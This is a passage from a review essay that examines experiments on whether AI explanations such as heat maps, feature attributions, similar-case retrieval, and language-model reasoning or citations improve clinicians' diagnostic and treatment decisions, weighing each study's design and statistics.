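Participants' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Each participant then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith for the University of Michigan, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction. The heat maps for the biased models marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the older patients, so attentive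 participants had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

| Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps might have undone more than half of the damage or added to it, but they clearly did not undo all of it. With the standard model, the heat maps appeared to add 1.5 points, but the intervals for the two groups overlap heavily.

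This is a serious problem for the idea that clinicians will catch a bad recommendation if they can review its basis, because here the basis was on the screen and visibly wrong. One likely reason they missed the error is that they did not know what to look for. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know that a model can use age as a shortcut would probably take a red patch over a bone for a technical quirk. Training might help, but this experiment did not test it.

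### Heat maps against similar cases

Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations by example more promising than heat maps, because examples encourage doctors to compare cases instead of just looking at the highlighted areas. But their strongest evidence is an experiment on 118 people who were not medical experts. Participants found altered images, which showed what would have changed the model's answer, more satisfying and easier to understand than heat maps.

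*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with similar-case retrieval in a study of 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. The AI was an older image classifier released with a public X-ray dataset, and the researchers chose the images so that it was wrong on a third of them. Three X-rays came with no AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis.

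| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and similar cases | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, its diagnosis alone added 19 points, the heat map added one more point, and the similar cases added five more than the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues present the similar cases as the best method, but the confidence intervals for the diagnosis alone (51% to 76%) and the similar cases (57% to 81%) overlap so much that the advantage may not be real.

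The right-hand column shows no harm from wrong advice, but this is weak evidence that such advice is harmless. Physicians with no AI got only 24% of those X-rays right, which suggests that the images were hard for people as well as for the classifier. Wrong advice could therefore change few correct answers to incorrect ones, which left explanations few such errors to prevent. The similar cases all showed the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, as in the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues.

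Other evidence in this field is more favourable to explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that explanations helped, and in one of its experiments radiologists judged whether each of 50 real chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Only seven did, so the experiment tested the ability to find a lesion on just those seven images.

### When more detail helps and when it doesn't

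In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tried giving more explanation to 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists and oncologists. Their system used two neural networks, one to outline possible tumours and one to classify the image. It was trained on 780 breast ultrasound images and was 81% accurate.

The clinicians first diagnosed ten images without AI. They then did four more rounds of ten, each with more information than the last:

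1. The AI's label (healthy, benign or malignant).
2. The label and a probability for each of the three classes.
3. The label, the probabilities and the estimated location of the tumour.
4. The same, with the location divided into areas of high and low confidence.

Accuracy was higher with AI than without it in all four rounds. It was about 74% with either the label alone or the probabilities, but about 66% when the display added the location and 67% when it added the confidence areas. Clinicians found the most detailed display harder to understand than the label alone and took longer to decide with it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the four displays.

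Rezaeian and colleagues warn that the harm from explanations may outweigh the benefit. This could be right, but everyone went through the rounds in the same order. Some of the fall could have been caused by tiredness, since the clinicians had already judged 30 images by the third AI round, or by a harder set of images.

For melanoma, changing the kind of explanation has been the more promising approach. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* names the recognised characteristics it has detected and marks where they are, so a dermatologist gets reasons in familiar terms. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part in its evaluation. The gains were only in ratings, with clinicians reporting more confidence in their diagnoses and more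 trust in the system than with a conventional AI.

In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested whether explanations improved accuracy. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles diagnosed correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013).

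This is one of the better results for explanations, because the study compared AI support with explanations to the same kind of support without them. But the gain was small, roughly half an image per dermatologist. The second phase reused the photographs from the first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same moles again. A control group that saw the AI without explanations in both phases would have shown how much.

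Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The dermatologists' gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

### The same explanation can help one clinician and hurt another

Individual results in the melanoma experiment varied a good deal around the average. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues at Oxford, focuses on this kind of variation. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, held at least a day apart, first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and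 an explanation.

The model was a neural network that compared parts of a new image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanations showed clinicians heat maps and the matching image patches. For example, if a patch of the new scan resembled a patch from a scan of a 30-week fetus, the match would count towards an estimate of about 30 weeks.

The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Agreement with the model rose only from 70% to 73%. Six clinicians did better with explanations and four did worse, with individual results ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6 days.

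In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. People who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved, but one clinician who found it "interesting" to see how the AI reached its conclusion saw their error grow by 4.6 days. Another, whose error grew by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Losing interest was a disadvantage here because the model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days.

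Some of this variation is probably noise. Nobody did the second stage twice, so it is unclear how much a clinician's average error would have changed between two rounds with identical support. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally work out fetal age from measurements, not by eye. With ten people, the experiment is better evidence that averages can mislead than of how often explanations do harm.

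Training and specialty probably explain part of the variation in other settings. Jackson and colleagues found that experts usually trusted AI less than non-experts did, and in two studies experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. This is consistent with the chest X-ray findings, in which the arrows had a clear effect only on physicians who were not radiologists.

### Do heat maps mark the right region?

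All of this assumes that the explanation is accurate. In a 2024 study described by Ud Din and colleagues, ten radiologists rated heat maps for prostate MRI poorly on every measure, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. A companion study found that such explanations did not improve the detection of prostate lesions. In a third study, also on prostate MRI, seven radiologists did better with explanations based on medical concepts, but the studies' designs differ too much to compare the results directly.

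Technical tests have found similar problems. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that heat maps are worse at locating abnormalities than networks built to locate them. This is not very surprising, because a classifier only has to get the label right, and it can do so from part of a tumour or from something beside it.

They also cite a more basic failure in many heat map methods, whose maps do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. One can test for this by replacing what the model has learned with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it was probably tracing edges and contrasts in the image, and the doctor has learned nothing about the model from it.

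A heat map that marks the wrong region may therefore misrepresent what the model relied on, in which case the doctor should ignore the map. Or the model may have actually relied on the wrong region, in which case the doctor should distrust the diagnosis. The heat map can look identical in both cases, and the doctor can't tell them apart by comparing it with a specialist's outline of the tumour.

### The argument against explaining single decisions

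In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that the explanation methods of the time could not provide reassurance about individual decisions. They recommended thoroughly validating the model instead, both on data similar to its training data and on data from elsewhere.

The main problem with a heat map is that it leaves the doctor to work out why a region mattered, which *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* calls the interpretability gap. If a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole, confirmation bias will lead them to assume that the AI used it, although the AI may have responded to something else in the same area. If the area contains nothing of interest, the dermatologist can't tell what the AI based its diagnosis on. The map doesn't show that the diagnosis is right in either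 case.

The evidence on heat maps mostly supports this argument. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports it especially strongly, because the maps contained a warning and clinicians still did much worse than without AI. Ud Din and colleagues describe a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty heat map algorithm cannot be the reason.

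One argument for explanations is that they can expose a model's reliance on false patterns. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor. The prediction might be accurate in one hospital and fail in another where priests visit at different times. This is a good reason for developers and clinicians to inspect a model before anyone uses it, when they have time to look for patterns across many patients. A doctor with one X-ray and one heat map may not be able to do the same, and in the Michigan experiment heat maps did not significantly reduce the damage from biased models. Even the inspection may miss false patterns, since Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations were ineffective at finding them.

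The melanoma system's developers agree that validation is important, but think that doctors also need to see the model's reasons to trust it justifiably, and that better explanations can close the gap. Naming a characteristic such as an irregular border removes some of the guesswork, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a study of six clinicians that Ud Din and colleagues describe, explanations based on named attributes and typical examples raised confidence in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

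Validation also has limits. The classifier that Chanda and colleagues used had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test images and 76.9% on external ones. A hospital needs to know this before buying such a system, and couldn't learn it from a heat map. But a doctor who knows that the AI is wrong about a fifth of the time still has to decide whether it is wrong about this patient. Average accuracy isn't enough to decide that, and Ghassemi and colleagues are probably right that heat maps aren't either.

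Two small experiments by Cabitza and colleagues come closest to a counterexample, and they are the only ones that Ud Din and colleagues count as improving safety. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases in place of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. Neither experiment used the written reasons that radiologists can now get from language models. But the second display gave clinicians explicit evidence against a diagnosis, which the heat maps and matching X-rays in the larger experiments left out.

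## Do explanations help when AI predicts risk or recommends treatment?

A biopsy can show whether a classifier labeled a mole correctly, but there is usually no such test for a treatment recommendation. In sepsis, for example, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care try to restore blood pressure with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), or both. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. If the patient dies, the doctor can't find out whether a different choice would have saved them.

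Experts also disagree with each other. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments each. Physicians working without AI chose, between them, an average of almost eight different treatments per patient.

Another problem with risk predictions is that acting on one can change the outcome. If software warns that a patient will deteriorate and the doctor prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Treatment models also learn from records, and *Precision medicine in sepsis* warns that these models may simply reproduce past prescribing habits.

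Researchers therefore need a substitute for the right answer. Some ask a panel of experts to score every option. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* took the correct prognosis for its lung cancer vignettes from the medical literature. Other researchers use no substitute and measure only how far doctors move towards the advice, which makes their results easy to misread.

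### Explained advice on blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compares three formats for presenting software's advice to clinicians: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. SHAP is a popular method for calculating the Shapley values used in feature attributions. The participants, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of prescribing blood products before operations, made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the advice.

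| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians moved about half the way from their first estimate to the software's when they saw only the result, and nearly three quarters of the way when they saw both explanations. This fraction, called the weight of advice, rose most among senior faculty, from 0.34 to 0.73. In surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

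Clinicians clearly preferred the fullest format, but the reason is less clear. No format gave the clinical explanation without the chart, so the chart's effect can't be separated out and may have been small. People may also just prefer words to charts. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public trusted explanations from another attribution method more than those from SHAP, but the format seemed to account for most of the difference. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts, although several needed someone to explain the axes first.

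The experiment did not vary whether the advice was correct, so it can't show whether the explanations were good for patients or merely persuasive. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends four, and an explanation brings the surgeon closer to four. The explanation has helped if the patient needs four units, but if the patient needs only two, it has contributed to an unnecessary transfusion.

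Even ratings don't always improve with explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a tool's recommendations did not significantly change professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

### Good and bad advice on antidepressants

An older experiment did vary the quality of the advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without AI and twelve with a recommendation, which was wrong in a third of those twelve. The researchers wrote the recommendations and presented each as the output of a different model. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best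 (1) choice.

Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation
- prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

Without AI, clinicians scored an average of 0.36.

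| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Patient features | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Incorrect advice lowered the average score to 0.30. Clinicians did worst when the bad advice came with a list of features, the only format in which they scored significantly lower than without AI. But the differences between the four formats were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that listing features made bad advice more harmful. There was also no sign that explanations protected clinicians from bad advice.

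Clinicians who saw correct advice scored 0.38 on average, not significantly better than without AI. Always following the advice would have scored 1, so they evidently ignored most of what they saw. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

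The low scores make the results harder to interpret. Psychiatrists scored 0.36 on antidepressant choice, perhaps because the cases were very difficult or because the specialists' idea of the best drug was too narrow. Jacobs and colleagues also recruited participants over two days, mainly through social media, for a $20 gift card, so some may have rushed.

### Explained doses in intensive care

Much of the research on sepsis uses the AI Clinician, a system that learned from past patients' records which doses of fluid and vasopressor tended to precede survival. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested its advice on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed both for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the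 AI's doses with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

For the same patients, the AI's recommended doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one, compared with no advice. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without an explanation. The advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no detectable further effect.

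Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed explained advice. Some commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because AI could be valuable for finding patterns that doctors miss, but a doctor who judges an explanation by its medical plausibility will probably reject one based on an unfamiliar pattern.

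### Following part of the advice

These experiments show how much doctors changed their decisions but not what they were thinking. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients on a screen, using a replica of the AI Clinician. Clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in words. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a ranking of five possible treatments. The researchers chose patients for whom the AI's advice differed from usual practice.

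Clinicians rated the AI's usefulness 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with words alone, and they rated how much it added to their confidence 1.1 points higher. The chart did not noticeably change their decisions. They made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time in every format, compared with 33% when they couldn't see its advice. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so practice may have affected the ratings.

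The recordings revealed four ways of using the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | 7 | Kept their own plan throughout |
| Negotiate | 12 | Followed some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted the whole recommendation or none of it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One clinician who negotiated did not much object to a small dose of vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A study that records only whether doctors follow advice would count this as a rejection. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in a later position paper, *Over-Relying on Reliance*, that such measures miss much of what AI does for clinicians. They point out that even wrong advice might prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. This is possible, but a study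 would have to follow the decision through to the test to show it.

The SHAP chart in the 2023 study also did not explain why a treatment was best for a patient. The model first sorted patients into 750 groups and then recommended a treatment for each group. The chart explained only the sorting, so even an accurate chart was of little use to someone who wanted to contest a treatment. One clinician asked why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart did not cover that step, and the clinician, who could not see a reason, rejected the advice.

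### Improving on poor advice

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats each item on the screen, such as an unusual feature of the case or what other doctors had done, as a separate aid to thinking, rather than treating an explanation as something that should make a doctor accept or reject a recommendation. In interviews with six care teams and think-aloud sessions with 25 physicians, the effects varied by item. For instance, some items helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, while others led them to consider alternatives.

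In their experiment with difficult sepsis cases, published in October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each of 228 physicians to one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment, and the researchers counted the top-scoring ones as optimal.

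| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better decisions than no AI. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), and it led to significantly better decisions than advice on which options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less directive advice to leave more room for physicians' own judgement.

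Physicians who saw the single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors. These similar choices were optimal far more often than less similar ones. Several physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

RAIR and RSR would not capture this kind of benefit when the physician's first plan was also poor, because the two measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong.

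But the single recommendation also had a drawback. Physicians chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The experiment varied the form of the advice, not its explanation, so it doesn't show whether explaining the advice would have helped physicians recognise the poor recommendations.

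### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Written cases leave out most of what happens on a ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. One piece of unsafe advice was to give a large increase in vasopressors to a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

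The researchers asked whether the physicians would stop a machine from carrying out the advice. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried three times to change the physician's mind, and two junior physicians gave in and let the unsafe advice through.

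This result is much better than those of the X-ray experiments, but the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. A dose that is somewhat too high would probably be harder to catch. The experiment also can't show whether explanations helped, because every recommendation came with four of them.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from where 19 of the physicians looked. Their gaze stopped on the AI screen an average of 962 times per unsafe case and 704 times per safe one. It stopped on each explanation an average of 94 times per unsafe case and 75 times per safe one, but this difference was not significant. Physicians who rated an explanation as useful did not look at it more.

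The experiment by Nagendran and colleagues was not a fair test of whether explanations protect physicians from unsafe AI advice, although they conclude that explanations did not appear to do so. The safe and unsafe versions of each case had identical explanations, so even a physician who studied them closely could not have used them to tell a dangerous dose from a reasonable one. The researchers also acknowledge that 19 people were too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations.

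### When two methods give different reasons

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, even when both work as intended. Researchers call this the disagreement problem.

Suppose a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating, starting from 10%. Fast breathing or low blood oxygen adds 20 percentage points, but the two together still add only 20 because the model treats them as signs of the same problem. A long hospital stay adds 4 points. A patient with all three has an estimated risk of 34%.

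One method, Shapley values, splits the 20 shared points evenly. Another removes one input at a time and records how far the estimate falls. If it removes fast breathing, low oxygen still adds the full 20 points, so the estimate doesn't change.

| Input | Shapley values | Removing one input at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast breathing | +10 | 0 |
| Low blood oxygen | +10 | 0 |
| Long hospital stay | +4 | +4 |

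A doctor who sees the first list will probably check the patient's lungs, while one who sees the second may conclude that only the long stay mattered. Both lists are accurate, but they answer different questions, and this matters to anyone who wants to contest the estimate. If a nurse entered the breathing rate wrongly, correcting it would leave the estimate at 34%, as the second list indicates, but someone who saw only the first list would expect the risk to fall by 10 points.

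Developers have to choose an explanation method, and the reader of the chart rarely learns why they chose it. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) report that their combination of model and SHAP gave simpler and more clinically sensible explanations than the alternatives. Choosing a method on those grounds is an understandable way to make a display readable, but it favours explanations that look plausible, which are not necessarily the most faithful to the model.

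Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about such conflicts. They showed each person correct warnings about two patients, with reasons from two methods. For one patient, the first method's main reason matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's reasons did. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

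Most participants were not very concerned, as long as the warning was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and some said that different evidence often leads to the same decision. This attitude makes sense for an alert meant mainly to bring someone to the bedside. It may be riskier for a treatment recommendation, where the reasons could affect which drug the patient gets. Every warning in the interviews was correct, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would handle conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

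### Do explanations matter less with experience?

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are first deciding whether to trust a tool, and that clinicians later judge it by how often it has been right. Participants thought that junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, and that explanations would be needed more for complex cases than for routine decisions such as allocating beds.

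This is plausible, but it is mostly a forecast, because none of the participants had used an AI tool for months and found that they needed explanations less. The researchers interviewed each of the 14 once, using a prototype. Eleven had used decision support, none of it driven by AI, and the other three worked with paper charts.

By contrast, physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* considered explanations more important after working through cases with them than before, while nurses' views did not change. In the blood product experiment, explanations shifted the decisions of senior faculty more than those of residents, although the senior group was small. Both accounts could be right if interest in explanations rises during the first few cases and falls after several months. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same clinicians over time and record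 how often they open the explanations, especially when the tool is wrong.

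## Do reasons and citations written by language models help doctors?

A language model can argue for its answer in writing and cite published sources, whereas a heat map marks a region and a feature attribution lists inputs. Two experiments from 2026 tested how such explanations affect doctors' decisions. One gave radiologists step-by-step reasoning, and the other gave dermatologists passages from guidelines and a textbook.

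### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. The cases came from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The original quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnoses.

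A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice that GPT-4 had written in advance from the same text and images, in one of three formats:

- a bare answer, meaning one diagnosis with brief reasons at most (24 radiologists)
- a differential diagnosis, meaning five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- a chain-of-thought explanation, meaning one diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale (23 radiologists).

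One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and many masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The chain-of-thought advice named melanoma of the eye and went through the evidence for it. The differential diagnosis began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma.

| Advice | GPT-4's top diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy from no AI (points, 95% interval) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
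| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain-of-thought | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the reasons that came with the diagnosis were correct.

Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the control group. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the bare-answer group (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), but that advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and other characteristics (P = 0.081). The bare answers also averaged 63 words and often included a sentence or two of reasoning, so the experiment mostly compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

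### Better explanations or better answers?

The prompts that changed the format of the advice also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. Its top diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, in 15 with the standard prompt, and in 13 when the prompt asked for a list.

If every radiologist had copied the advice without reading the reasoning, the chain-of-thought group would still have finished 5 points ahead of the bare-answer group, because its advice was correct in one more case. The actual lead was 7.2 points. Copying would have put the chain-of-thought group 15 points ahead of the differential group, more than the 9.7 points observed. The differential group had some compensation, because the right diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 16 of the 20 cases.

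Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and its explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought as with a bare answer. Second, they compared the groups only on cases where the advice was equally good in every format. Radiologists were right on 94.0% of these cases with chain-of-thought, 95.8% with a differential diagnosis, 89.6% with a bare answer and 77.6% without AI. Chain-of-thought had no significant effect in this comparison.

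The researchers point out that this second comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The reported percentages and group sizes also imply that it included only eight cases. Radiologists with AI got nearly all of them right, so no format could do much better than the others. A better experiment would attach different explanations to identical diagnoses.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch mistakes?

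Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their results support this in comparison with a differential diagnosis, but not in comparison with bare answers. Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. With bare answers, they did so 25.0% of the time when the brief reasons were correct and 30.6% when the reasons were also wrong.

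Differential diagnoses look much worse, with radiologists giving the wrong top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. A list of five possibilities may seem complete and so discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. But each format had different wrong cases (four for chain-of-thought, five for bare answers and seven for the differential), and some of the seven may just have been more tempting mistakes.

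Radiologists also showed little sign of judging a diagnosis by the quality of its reasoning. In the chain-of-thought group, they gave a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when its rationale was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. If they had been checking each step, the errors should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis, though those diagnoses may have been obvious from the scans.

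These figures show agreement, not changes of mind. Each radiologist gave only one answer per case, so the experiment yields no RAIR or RSR.

Radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in accuracy. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had its advice.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, several generations behind the models available in late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and many reason before they answer, regardless of the prompt. With such a model, the gap in accuracy between the formats would probably be smaller, which would make the effect of the explanation easier to isolate. But radiologists would also see fewer errors and might check less carefully.

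### Dermatologists and cited sources

A citation, unlike a rationale, points the doctor to a text that the model did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested such citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a question. If it rates the passages insufficient, it searches again with a new query, up to two more times. A language model then receives the ten best passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

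In the experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. For every question they followed three steps:

1. They chose an answer without help.
2. They saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported that answer.
3. They kept their own answer or changed it.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

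The gain doesn't show that the citations helped. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the answers alone might have produced all of it. Thinking about each question a second time may also have contributed.

Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician had rated at least one citation as supporting CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and their own was wrong (RAIR) | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong (RSR) |
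| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a citation supported it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small and the 95% intervals for resistance are wide (17% to 53% with perceived support, 79% to 100% without). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

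### Why this is an association

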